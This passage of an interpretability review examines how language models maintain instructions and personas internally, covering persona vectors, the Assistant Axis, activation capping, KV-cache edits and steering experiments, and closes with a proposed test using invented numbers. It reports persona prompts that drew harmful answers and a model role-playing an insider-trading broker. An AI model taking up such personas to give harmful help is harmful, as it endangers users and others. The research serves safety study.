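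The effect isn't specific to Claude. A replication tested 14 open models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Tulu 3 families, with 0.3 to 235 billion parameters, using teacher forcing to supply the sentence. All of them represented the word more strongly when told to think about it, and the gap showed no clear trend with size. It isn't known whether post-training creates this ability. The Tulu 3 checkpoints come from successive stages of post-training, but even the earliest had already had supervised fine-tuning. The next stage, DPO, narrowed the gap.

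These experiments show that an instruction can change a model's internal activity throughout a sentence without changing the sentence, but not that the response tokens store the word. Attention heads could fetch it from the prompt again at each new token. In Lindsey's examples, the similarity often rose sharply at a few tokens and stayed low at the rest, which would fit attention heads fetching the word only occasionally. Lindsey suggests a simple version of such a mechanism, in which the instruction marks certain tokens as worth attending to. The effect probably doesn't require anything more sophisticated if even a model with 0.3 billion parameters shows it.

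The activity also doesn't meet the definition of a control state, since it has no visible effect on the output. In the newer Claude models, the word's representation returns to baseline by the final layer. In older ones, it is still above baseline at that layer, as if the model were closer to saying the word. The open Qwen and Gemma models copied the sentence about equally well with either prompt.

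These results also don't conflict with the fading that Xiang measured, because each test covered only a single sentence. With a = 0.6, the offset at token 32 is still 66% of the offset at token 16. Researchers could test whether post-trained models hold an instruction for longer than base models hold a description by telling a model to think about aquariums while it copies several pages, then measuring how strongly it still represents the word at the end.

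## How a persona is held across tokens and turns

Post-training gives a model a default persona, the helpful AI assistant, which shapes its replies even when the prompt doesn't mention it. A system prompt that describes a nurse or a pirate can replace this persona for a conversation. The control state for a persona has to last longer than the one for a single reply in Spanish. It should also persist through the user's messages, when the model processes text without generating any.

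### Persona vectors

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 as directions for character traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate. To extract one, researchers have the model answer the same questions under system prompts that ask for the trait and others that ask for its opposite. A second model scores the replies from 0 to 100, and the researchers discard those that don't show the intended behaviour. They then average the activations over the tokens of each reply, and subtract the mean for one set of replies from the mean for the other to get the persona vector. Because of this averaging, the vector is what Ye and colleagues call a mixed state, which partly reflects the style of the text.

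A persona vector can also affect words and actions differently. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) had Qwen 2.5-7B divide $100 between itself and another player. Steering with an altruism vector raised the average gift from $15 to as much as $55. But in some games, a forgiveness vector made the model's language more forgiving and its choices less forgiving. For example, it talked about rebuilding trust but sent the other player a cautious $30.

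### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the persona a model has when nobody assigns one. They used Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and a list of 275 roles that ranged from consultant to ghost. Each model answered 240 questions under five system prompts per role, which gave 1,200 replies. A judge model checked whether each reply played the role fully, partly or not at all. Averaging the activations over the tokens of the accepted replies gave a role vector. For the default persona, the models answered the same questions without a system prompt or with a neutral one such as "Respond as yourself". The Assistant Axis is the difference

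axis = mean(h over default replies) − mean(vectors of fully played roles)

Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, gave a similar result. At the middle layer, the first component of the role vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the axis in every model. Roles such as reviewer and consultant are at one end of this component, and bards and ghosts are at the other. Distance from the Assistant is therefore the main difference between these roles inside the models. The result depends on which roles are included, though, and a list with fewer supernatural characters might have a different first component.

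The axis also affects behaviour. When a prompt cast Qwen as a debugger, it still gave its name as Qwen. When Lu and colleagues steered it away from the Assistant, it answered the same prompt by introducing itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over ten years of experience. Stronger steering made Llama and Gemma write mystical, theatrical prose.

### Drift without a system prompt

To see whether the default persona lasts, Lu and colleagues had other AI models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed near the Assistant end when they helped with code or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. They had no system prompt, so the drift can't come from declining attention to one.

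Lu and colleagues also tested how well the meaning of a user's message predicts where the next reply lies on the axis. The meaning explained 53–77% of the variation in position, but only 10% of the variation in the change since the previous reply. They conclude that the position depends mostly on the latest message rather than on the position of the previous reply, which would mean that the persona is largely determined anew at each turn.

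The regression is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because messages in the same conversation resemble each other. If each message were unrelated to the one before and explained 65% of the variance in position, the change in position between two replies would have twice the variance of the position itself. The latest message should then explain about 65 / 2 ≈ 33% of the variance in that change. It actually explains 10%, which suggests that the prediction relies heavily on differences between whole conversations, such as those about therapy and those about coding. The regression can't separate the effect of the latest message from that of the ones before it.

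In one conversation, Qwen played an information broker who arranges insider trading. After the user asked for several ordinary explanations, Qwen's activations returned to the Assistant range. It then refused a request for a fake passport in half of the runs, although it had consistently given unethical information earlier. The instruction to play the broker was still in the context, so the instruction alone wasn't enough to maintain the persona.

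### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues then tried to prevent drift by setting a minimum for the projection onto the axis:

h' = h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis, scaled to length one, and τ is the minimum. With τ = 5, a token with a projection of 3 has it raised to 5, and a token with a projection of 8 keeps it. Stolfo and colleagues' formula for format constraints would set both projections to the same value.

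The cap has to act on several layers at once. The best settings covered layers 46–53 of 64 in Qwen and 56–71 of 80 in Llama. Lu and colleagues set the threshold τ at the 25th percentile of projections across their role-playing and default replies, which they describe as roughly the Assistant's typical value. Since the default Assistant lies at the high end of the axis, they presumably counted the percentile down from that end.

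The cap reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% on 1,100 prompts that use a persona to get harmful answers, without lowering overall performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Without the cap, these prompts succeeded 65–89% of the time across the three models, so a 60% cut would still leave about a quarter to a third of the replies harmful. The same questions asked without a persona prompt produced harmful replies at most 4.5% of the time.

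Lu and colleagues also chose the layers and the threshold using results from these same tests, so the figures are probably somewhat too favourable. None of the capability tests measures role-play that a user legitimately wants, which is what a cap is most likely to damage. Still, the experiment shows that position on the axis influences harmful behaviour, and that researchers can control it without a general loss of ability.

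### The persona before post-training

Much of this structure exists in base models. When Lu and colleagues ran the instruct model's replies through the base version of Gemma, they found almost the same principal components. However, both models processed the same text, so the similarity may only mean that both represent how text written as a ghost differs from text written as a consultant.

Steering gives better evidence. Lu and colleagues took the axis from the instruct versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, added it to the base models, and had them complete openings such as "My job is to". When steered towards the Assistant, the models wrote completions that described therapists and consultants more often and people with a religious purpose less often. Lu and colleagues infer that the Assistant builds on helpful human characters from pretraining and that post-training adds other associations,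 such as being an AI.

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, found usable persona vectors much earlier in training, after only 0.22% of OLMo-3 7B's pretraining. Base models don't reliably follow system prompts, so to get the vectors, the researchers described a character in the third person and asked what that character would do. The traits developed at different rates, and humour was still hard to steer at the end of pretraining. Even the early vectors steered the finished instruct model, although the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their final versions.

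Post-training weakened the effects of the evil and sycophancy vectors, mainly during DPO. In these models, post-training therefore seems to select a default from personas the base model can already represent and to weaken the influence of some others.

### While the model reads the user

A persona could stay active throughout a conversation, or the model could restore it each time it starts to write. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) ran two small experiments on this with Qwen 3 32B. Both used a conversation in which the user gradually leads the model to describe itself as conscious, and Beckmann and Butlin call the resulting persona Aura.

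In one experiment, Beckmann and Butlin capped the model's activations only while it was writing. This kept its replies near the Assistant end of the axis, while the uncapped model's replies drifted away. At the user's tokens, however, the two runs had nearly identical projections throughout the conversation. They should have differed there too if the persona had stayed active during the user's turns. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that the persona region is active only while the model writes, and that the model uses the same axis to represent the user while it reads.

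The user's messages were the same in both runs, which fits this reading but also fits the simpler explanation that the projection only reflects whatever text the model is processing. Lu and colleagues built the axis from reply tokens, so it could miss a persona that takes another form while the model is reading. Still, the result is evidence against one fixed direction staying active throughout a conversation.

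Beckmann and Butlin propose that the key-value cache carries the persona from one reply to the next. When a new reply begins, attention heads would read the persona from the model's earlier replies. This would be a longer version of the relay path that Xiang measured within a text.

To test the proposal, they ran Qwen on an Aura conversation and then moved the cached keys and values towards the Assistant by about 15%, in layers 32–47 and only at the tokens of the model's own replies. The words in the context stayed the same. When they asked "who are you?" ten times, the unedited model always called itself a "ghost in the machine", and the edited one always called itself a language model. Over 12 further questions, the edit lowered a judge's average rating from 5.5 to 2.1, on a scale where 0 is fully Assistant and 9 is fully Aura.

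Editing the cached states can therefore change the persona even when the visible conversation still points to Aura. But as with any steering, the edit may have added an Assistant signal rather than removed the one that normally sustains Aura. Equally large edits in random directions, or at the user's tokens, would help show whether the model reads its past persona specifically from its own replies.

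Other experiments support the broader claim that cached states alone can influence later answers. *qwen introspection* describes steering Qwen2.5-Coder-32B with a concept while the cache fills, then removing the steering before asking about it. In *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)*, injecting a concept raised the probability of a "yes" from 0.8% to 39.9% when the prompt included a document about introspection. Without the document, the average rise was below 1%.

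In normal use, the cache carries a persona inferred from earlier text into the next reply, but it is not a separate memory of that persona. Beckmann and Butlin point out that a provider that moves a conversation to another server usually rebuilds almost exactly the same cache from the transcript.

### Replacing one persona's cache with another's

Sun and colleagues intervened on this route more directly in *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression*. One system prompt made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a terse emergency nurse, and another made it Priya, an anxious coding bootcamp graduate. They asked the model to explain, as each persona, why a sourdough starter had died.

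The researchers recorded the keys and values from a reply in Priya's persona. Then the model answered as the nurse, and after each token the researchers overwrote its cache with the recorded keys and values, either in every layer or in one band of layers. They counted phrases typical of Priya, such as "um", "oh no" and "bootcamp". They also measured word variety, the number of different words divided by the total number of words.

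The shift in the table compares how far the final activations at layer 28 are from the nurse's typical state and from Priya's. Positive values mean the activations are closer to Priya's. The last two columns come from a control in which both personas processed identical tokens.

| Layers replaced | Priya markers per 100 words | Word variety | Shift | Shift, identical tokens | Markers, identical tokens |
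|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 0.3 | 0.85 | −1.38 | −1.09 | 0.0 |
| 9–20 | 15.5 | 0.77 | +3.83 | +3.60 | 10.7 |
| 21–31 | 10.5 | 0.39 | +4.09 | +2.42 | 9.2 |
| All | 24.8 | 0.65 | +3.96 | +2.83 | 3.3 |

Replacing the middle layers worked best, because it produced many of Priya's phrases with little loss of word variety. Replacing only four layers at a time had less effect, with 0.5 markers for layers 9–12, 5.6 for layers 13–16 and 6.2 for layers 17–20.

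The paper's introduction states that neither early nor late layers transfer markers, but its results contradict this for late layers. The late layers' density of 10.5 is about two thirds that of the middle layers, and a stricter count only lowers it to 10.3. The data support the narrower claim that only the middle layers combine many markers with varied text.

Repetition also makes the marker counts hard to compare. With the whole cache replaced, the model wrote phrases such as "three months, three months, three months", and "three months" is one of Priya's markers. This may be why full replacement scored higher than Priya's system prompt. In a separate test with longer replies, the first 40 words contained 28.3 markers per 100 words after full replacement, 17.5 with Priya's system prompt, and 16.7 after replacing only the middle layers.

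Priya's recorded cache contains her system prompt and the words of her reply, so the main experiment can't separate the persona from the text. The control with identical tokens addresses this by copying keys and values from Priya's run into the nurse's. The internal shift remained, and for the middle layers it was almost as large as before, so the imported words can't fully explain it.

The control's result for full replacement is puzzling, however. If the entire cache came from Priya's run and the tokens were the same, every layer would compute what it computes in that run, and the text should look like Priya's normal writing. But the generated text contained only 3.3 markers per 100 words, and its word variety was 0.57. Either the replacement left part of the cache unchanged, or it disrupted the model in a way unrelated to the persona.

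Sun and colleagues also tested only one model, one question and one pair of personas, chosen because they were unusually far apart. Each condition had ten samples of 50 tokens, or roughly 40 words, so a density of 15.5 means about six markers per reply. Many of the markers are hesitations, which could also appear when text gets worse. The experiment supports a role for cached states in the middle layers, but Beckmann and Butlin's edit is better evidence that the model's own replies help maintain the persona, because it changed only the reply positions.

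### Does a model push back against steering?

Sun and colleagues turned to the cache because steering the residual stream seemed to have no lasting effect. At each token, they pushed the activations at layer 24 or 28 towards Priya. They then compared the size of the push, F, with the change from the pushed state to the next token's state before its own push:

R = ‖h(next token, before push) − h(this token, after push)‖ / ‖F‖

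With strong pushes, R was between 0.98 and 1.00, and the change pointed almost exactly the opposite way. Sun and colleagues call this "reset dynamics" and describe it as a restoring force that cancels each push.

The same numbers would appear without any such force. Suppose the state along one direction is 10 at every token without intervention. Adding 5 at one token makes it 15 there, but the next token is still at 10 because nothing was added to it. The change from one token to the next is −5, so R is 1 and the change is exactly opposite to the push.

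When researchers add a push at layer 28 of a transformer, it changes the keys and values only in the layers above. The next token's state at layer 28 depends on the cached keys and values in layers up to 28, which the push didn't reach. The push can therefore affect that state only by changing which word the model writes.

If D is the difference between the two tokens' states before either push, then

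R = ‖D − F‖ / ‖F‖

and when D is perpendicular to F,

R = √(1 + (‖D‖ / ‖F‖)²)

This predicts that R rises when the push is weak. Sun and colleagues' weakest push, of size 4.0, gave R = 1.64, which implies that tokens ordinarily differ by about 5.2. With that value, the formula predicts 1.04 for a push of 17.8 and 1.01 for a push of 35.5, and the measured values were 1.00 and 0.98. A force that matched every push would have kept R near 1 for the weak push too.

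Another of their tests supports the same conclusion. When the model could attend only to the system prompt, and not to any earlier token of its reply, R was 1.00. The model could not access the earlier pushes to its activations, so it could hardly have been resisting them. The ratio shows that the model computes each token's state at that layer afresh. By the same reasoning, R should also be near 1 for strong pushes at early and middle layers, which Sun and colleagues leave as an open question.

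Steering still leaves a trace because the push changes the cache in higher layers. Sun and colleagues cite work by Kang and colleagues in which such leftover states disrupted later turns of a dialogue. Steering can also act through the text the model generates. In a small pilot, a constant push at layer 28 produced fluent text in Priya's style at one strength and repetitive text at a higher one.

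*Drift No More?* makes a similar inference about whole conversations. It measures how far a model's predictions diverge from those of GPT-4.1 at each turn, and fits

change in divergence = a + b · current divergence

A negative slope b can't by itself distinguish a restoring force from random variation around a stable average. For example, a die has no memory of previous rolls, but its rolls give a b of −1, because the next roll is on average 2.5 lower after a six and 2.5 higher after a one.

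A better test is whether a model recovers while the steering continues. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models towards irrelevant topics at every token. In one reply, Llama-3.3-70B was asked about probability and began to write about body positions, then stopped, wrote that it had made a mistake and returned to the question. It restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of 4,877 steered replies. Four smaller models did so in less than 1%. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 replies.

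The text itself seems to trigger most restarts. McKenzie and colleagues gave the off-topic openings to an unsteered copy of the model, which corrected itself in 7–13.5% of cases, compared with 2–3% for the steered model. Restarts can therefore be explained without an internal signal that detects steering.

The text after the restart is harder to explain. In 447 cases, the researchers compared how well steered text stayed on topic after different openings. It scored 8.7 with no opening, 30.4 after an ordinary on-topic passage, and 54.5 after the model's own correction. Recent on-topic text accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest could come from an internal response or from the correction being a clearer reminder of the question.

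Some evidence suggests that internal activity contributes. Switching off 26 sparse-autoencoder features associated with on-topic and off-topic text reduced the share of replies with a restart from 7.4% to 5.5%. Switching off random features didn't reduce successful recoveries. But this experiment tested whether replies stayed on topic, which a model might do without maintaining a persona. Researchers could test personas the same way by steering a model away from the Assistant, then comparing how well it recovers after its own correction and after an equally long passage in the Assistant's style.

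## How to tell whether a control state was formed and kept

A control state has to represent an instruction, make the output follow it, and last as long as the instruction applies. Most experiments measure only one of these properties, which isn't enough to establish the others. Researchers can therefore conclude too much from an accurate probe, a successful steering vector, a compliant reply or a failed reply.

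### Readable but not used

Small transformers trained on sequences of brackets are a clean example because researchers know exactly what the task requires. To close a bracket correctly, a model needs to know which open bracket came last. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports that probes could read this bracket from the activations, along with the nesting depth and a measure of distance. The models barely needed two of these three quantities, since removing the directions for depth and distance had almost no effect on performance. Blocking attention to the last open bracket destroyed performance, although the comparison is a little uneven because this is a different kind of intervention.

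The same gap can exist inside a single probe. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) told Gemma 2 9B to give false answers about factual statements and split a truth probe into sparse-autoencoder features. They ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the probe's direction, and separately by how sensitive the model's "True" or "False" answer was to each. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing 16 features that ranked high in both changed 13% of the answers, compared with 6% for 16 features that ranked high only for alignment with the probe and 1% for 16 random features.

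The contrast is weaker than it looks because the shared features were chosen partly for their influence on the answer, so they were bound to do better. On statements not used in the ranking, the gap shrank to 12.2% against 8.5%. A feature's alignment with the probe also doesn't measure how active the feature is, and removing an inactive feature has no effect. When Tiwari and colleagues took activity into account, 16 features chosen from the probe's reading changed 17.6% of the answers. A probe can therefore help researchers find what a model uses, but its accuracy doesn't show that they have found it.

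### Robots that follow the scene

Robot policies can encode an instruction without acting on it. A vision-language-action model receives camera images and a written instruction, and outputs movements. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) left the scene unchanged but rewrote the instruction to name another object within reach. In simulation, four models went for the original object in 86.5–98.3% of trials and for the requested one in 0.5–13.0%. Yet in the two models they probed, a linear probe identified the requested object almost perfectly.

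The probe's input was the average activation over the instruction's tokens, which include the object's name, so near-perfect accuracy was almost guaranteed. That accuracy doesn't show that the information reached the part of the network that determines movement. Jiang and colleagues don't claim to have found a causal mechanism.

*Beyond Linear Decodability* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied world action models, which predict future video as well as movements, and probed the image positions where an instruction would have to take effect. The probe classified each patch of the camera image by whether it belonged to the requested object. In a model that mostly ignored instructions, the probe was right 51.5% of the time on average over layers and sites, where chance is 50%. After training on scenes with several possible instructions, the figure was 77.5%. An instruction can thus be easy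 to decode at its own words but almost undetectable at the image positions where it is needed.

A faint signal was there all the same. To isolate it, Ji and colleagues compared the activations at two objects, A and B, under instructions to pick up one or the other:

signal = ½ · [(a(A) − b(A)) − (a(B) − b(B))]

a and b are the activations at the two objects, and the letter in brackets marks the object named in the instruction. Whatever stays the same under both instructions cancels, including the objects' appearance and the model's learned preference for one of them. Adding 32 times this signal at the requested object raised success from 3.8% to 53.0%. Moving the learned preference to the requested object worked about as well (50.8%). Ji and colleagues conclude that the instruction does influence the action, but a stronger learned preference overrides it.

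A signal at 32 times its normal size could also work in a way that the original never does. The training experiment provides better evidence. It rewarded the model for making the requested object readable, and at one layer the signal's length grew from 3.4 to 14.1 while its direction hardly changed. Success across the whole benchmark rose from 5.1% to 65.1%. Training may have altered later layers too, but an instruction that appears to be encoded and ignored may sometimes be encoded too weakly to prevail over competing signals.

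### Steerable but not used

Barez and colleagues describe steering as a causality test for probes. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) show in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* that this test can be weak. They asked whether function vectors, the task vectors that Todd and colleagues built from attention heads, recreate a state the model reaches on its own.

Shih and colleagues tested Llama on translating English words into Spanish and Qwen on putting verbs into the past tense. Each prompt had a correct version and one with shuffled examples, which hide the task. They patched the last token's states from the correct run into the shuffled run, at an early layer and every layer after it. The table gives the effect of other interventions as a share of this patch's effect.

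| Intervention at the early layer only | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| State from the correct run | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Function vector at full strength | 54.4% | 82.4% |
| Function vector, scaled to the natural change | 0.7% | 1.7% |

The effective vectors were 77 times (Qwen) and 26 times (Llama) as long as the natural difference between the two runs. Direction still mattered in Llama, where no other vector of the same length exceeded 9%. In Qwen, even a random vector reached 18%, and three vectors built for comparison, including one from another task, did slightly better than the function vector. Comparing the function vector only with random vectors would not have shown this.

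The tests show that a vector can produce the right answer without recreating the model's own task state. Adding the vector also didn't seem to start a state that sustains itself, because the task-specific effect disappeared when the researchers subtracted the vector a few layers later. The tests don't prove that the models never use these directions. They covered only one task and one layer per model, and the natural task state might form in later layers or over several positions.

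The same paper has an example of an edit that a model clearly does use. Shih and colleagues fine-tuned 7B models on a puzzle in which each move changes a state, and the models wrote down the state after every move. One bit of that state depends on the order of the moves. The researchers flipped this bit in the activations at one written token without changing the token. If later computation uses the bit, the next state should follow from the flipped bit and the next move. This happened in 80% and 91% of cases in two versions of the puzzle, compared with about 2% for random edits. When the next move was different, the result changed to match, which wouldn't happen if the edit simply pushed the model towards one answer.

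Researchers can test an instruction this way too. If an edit turns "Do not mention the moon" into "Do not mention the sun", the model should start to avoid "sun" where it would otherwise use the word, and stop avoiding "moon".

### Compliance without a lasting state

The text already written can be enough to keep a reply compliant, as it seemed to be for the output language in Xiang's experiments. This complicates even careful behavioural tests, such as the one in *Repair as Representational Work* (2026). The researchers ask a model for a shopping-cart program, then tell it to store all money as whole numbers of the smallest unit, such as cents. They then make an unrelated request and finally ask for the full program. A trial counts towards persistence only if the model obeyed the rule when it first received it, so rules the model never took up aren't counted as lost. But by the last turn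 the conversation already contains code that uses whole cents, so a model can pass by copying that code even if the instruction no longer has any effect.

Output can also look right when the model has the wrong rule from the start. In *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed models a long game of rock-paper-scissors and asked them to work out the players' strategies and continue the game. Of 282 strategies that the models got wrong, 41.8% still produced almost exactly the right proportions of rock, paper and scissors, so a score based on those proportions would have counted them as successes.

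### Failure to form and failure to maintain

A reply that doesn't follow the instruction is just as ambiguous, because the model may never have represented the instruction, may have represented it without acting on it, or may have followed it for a while and then stopped.

Information can be present in a model even when its output is wrong. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the last layer found the right answer among about 50 candidates in 73.9% of the trials in which the model chose a wrong one. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) describes a similar gap for questions about which of two things causes the other. It takes the probe's reading and the model's yes-or-no answer from the same run. It also keeps each question and its reversed version together in either the training or the test data, so that the probe can't learn a test question from its reversed version.

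Reasoning models, which write out a train of thought before the answer, can follow instructions less often in their reasoning than in their answers. *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested six open models on 300 questions, each with an instruction such as writing in capitals, in JSON or in a particular language. One version of the prompt applied the instruction to the reasoning, and the other applied it to the answer. On average, 15.6% of the reasoning traces complied, compared with 57.3% of the answers. The 15.6% overstates how often the models followed the instructions, because some instructions were word limits, which the researchers set so that a model that ignored them would still comply about a fifth of the time.

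The models could therefore follow many of these instructions, at least in their answers. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 was told to reason in fewer than five words, and its reasoning began with a sentence about that limit that already exceeded it. The model plainly had access to the limit as it wrote, but the limit didn't control the length of its reasoning. Training seems to be part of the explanation, since fine-tuning on reasoning that followed the instructions raised one model's score from 11% to 27%.

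These scores can't show when each failure began. No model followed the instructions to reason in capitals or JSON, but a trace that starts in capitals and switches to normal case after 300 words gets the same zero as one that never uses capitals. Scoring each part of the trace separately would distinguish the two.

Reasoning before answering can also make a model worse at following instructions. In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models to reason step by step before answering, and compliance on IFEval fell in 13 of them. Llama 3 8B dropped from 75.2% to 59.0%. They also measured how strongly the answer's tokens attended to the words that state the constraints. This attention was usually lower after reasoning, and in Qwen2.5-1.5B it fell further in cases where reasoning had made compliance worse.

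Some of that fall in attention is inevitable because reasoning lengthens the context and dilutes it. If dilution caused the failures, compliance should fall as reasoning gets longer, but Li and colleagues found no meaningful correlation between reasoning length and compliance. Their measure also leaves out attention to any repetition of the constraint within the reasoning. The results suggest that the instruction loses influence during reasoning, but they don't show whether an internal state was lost.

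Wang and colleagues come closest to separating failure to form a control state from failure to keep it. They had models play a game for 1,000 rounds under rules such as "copy the opponent's last move". How often the models followed the rule mostly settled early and then stayed about level. The researchers infer that many failures came from the rule the model adopted at the start rather than from gradual decay. However, they measured rule-following over windows of 100 rounds, so a rule that the model lost after 40 rounds would look much like one it never had.

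Under teacher forcing, the models saw the true history and predicted only the next move. DeepSeek Reasoner was right 93.3% of the time, GPT-5 82.5%, GPT-5-mini 54.2% and DeepSeek Chat 52.5%. The two weaker models evidently had trouble applying the rule even for a single move. For the stronger ones, Wang and colleagues attribute part of the remaining error to the difficulty of maintaining the rule over a long game. But the true history contains repeated examples of the rule, so a model could also score well by working out the rule afresh at each move, without having kept it.

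### A test in order

A better test would combine observing the model's behaviour, reading its internal state and intervening on that state, all for the same instruction. The earlier example, "Do not mention the moon" in an explanation of tides, suits this test because following the instruction leaves little trace in the text.

1. Fix the behavioural score before looking at any activations. The researchers write a neutral text about tides with places where "moon" would be the natural next word, for example after "The main cause is the pull of the". The score is the probability of "moon" at each of these places. Unlike a pass or fail for the whole reply, it shows when the ban stops working.

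2. Compare with a matched prompt and with no instruction. "Do not mention the sun" has the same form and length but bans a different word, and the bare request gives the baseline. A third prompt, "Mention the moon", is needed to tell the ban from the word itself. (Some of Stolfo and colleagues' vectors for avoiding a word promoted it instead.) If the ban makes no difference even at the earliest place, it never took control, whatever a probe may find.

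3. Read the state before the first response token. The probe should learn from some wordings of the ban and be tested on others, with shuffled labels as a control. No reply exists yet, so the reply can't give the answer away. Success shows that the instruction is represented. Failure at one token says little: *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* found that averaging over generated tokens captured the content of a prompt better than any single token did. That average also reflects the generated text, so before the reply starts it is safer to try several prompt positions and layers.

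4. Intervene with a change of natural size. The researchers add the average difference between the two bans to the activations of the moon run:

   h' = h + [mean(h, sun ban) − mean(h, moon ban)]

If the model uses this state, "moon" should become more likely and "sun" less likely, while the length and accuracy of the reply stay the same. Random vectors of equal length should not have this effect, and ideally neither should vectors from unrelated instructions. If nothing changes, the next step is to test more layers and positions, then increase the vector's size. An effect that appears only at 30 times the natural size shows that the vector can change the model's output, but it is little evidence of what the model normally does.

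5. Repeat the reading and the intervention at several depths of the response, such as tokens 20, 100, 200 and 400. In one series, every run processes the identical neutral text. In the other, the model writes freely. The first isolates the internal state, and the second shows whether its loss matters in real replies. A probe trained at the end of the prompt may fail later only because the representation has changed direction, so each depth also needs a probe of its own.

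6. Remove access to the prompt, the cached states and the text in turn. With identical text and prompts of equal length, researchers can assemble a mixed cache that takes the prompt's keys and values from the moon run and those of the reply from the sun run, or the reverse. To test the text, they keep the sun prompt and swap the neutral text for one that a model wrote under the moon ban, recomputing the cache. They also need to remove these sources in combination, in case one can stand in for another.

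The results at a late token would then have these meanings:

| Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| A probe reads the ban, but the ban never lowered the score | represented, never in control |
| The ban lowers the score early but not late, with identical text | formed, not maintained |
| The ban works only with the moon run's prompt in the cache | the model keeps fetching the instruction from the prompt |
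| The ban works with only the moon run's reply states | the response carries the state |
| Either part of the cache is enough | there are redundant copies |
| "Moon" is unlikely only after text written under the ban | the text carries the instruction |

A control state still counts as maintained if the model keeps retrieving the instruction from the prompt, because the state affects later tokens. But that state would disappear if the software cut the start of a long conversation from the context, while a state held in the response could survive.

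### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose researchers run this test with identical text and get the following results. The numbers are invented. The last four columns give the probability of "moon" where it would be the natural next word.

| Token | Probe accuracy | Sun ban | Moon ban | Moon ban, edited | Moon ban, random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 95% | 60% | 5% | 50% | 6% |
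| 100 | 95% | 60% | 20% | 48% | 21% |
| 200 | 95% | 60% | 45% | 55% | 45% |
| 400 | 95% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

At token 20, the ban lowers the probability by 55 percentage points. The edit restores 45 of those points and the random edit restores 1, so the model had formed a control state. The edit's effect then shrinks to 28 points at token 100, 10 at token 200 and 0 at token 400, but the probe stays at 95% throughout and doesn't detect this decline.

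Free generation could also hide the change. Suppose 90% of the replies never mention the moon after token 200. By then they may be describing harbours and fishing boats, where the word is unlikely to come up anyway. A researcher who had only the probe and the replies would conclude that the model had kept the ban. But the identical text still has places for "moon" at token 400, and the ban makes no difference there.

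The column for the unedited moon ban is needed to interpret an edit that does nothing. If the probability in that column had still been 5% at token 400, the ban would still have been working, and the edit would have missed whatever carries it. Mixed caches could then help locate what the edit missed. At token 100, for instance, the probability might be 25% if only the prompt's part of the cache came from the moon run, and 55% if only the reply's part did. Most of the ban's effect would then come directly from the prompt.

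The reply is the same in every run, so the information the probe detects at token 400 must ultimately come from the prompt, perhaps because a few heads still attend to the word "moon". To find out whether this signal is too weak to affect the output or no longer connected to it, the researchers could reverse the edit so that it strengthens the ban. If doubling the natural difference lowers the probability to 15% and a random vector of the same length has no effect, the signal has probably become too weak to affect the output. If even a much larger increase has no effect, the probe is probably detecting something that the model no longer uses to choose its words.
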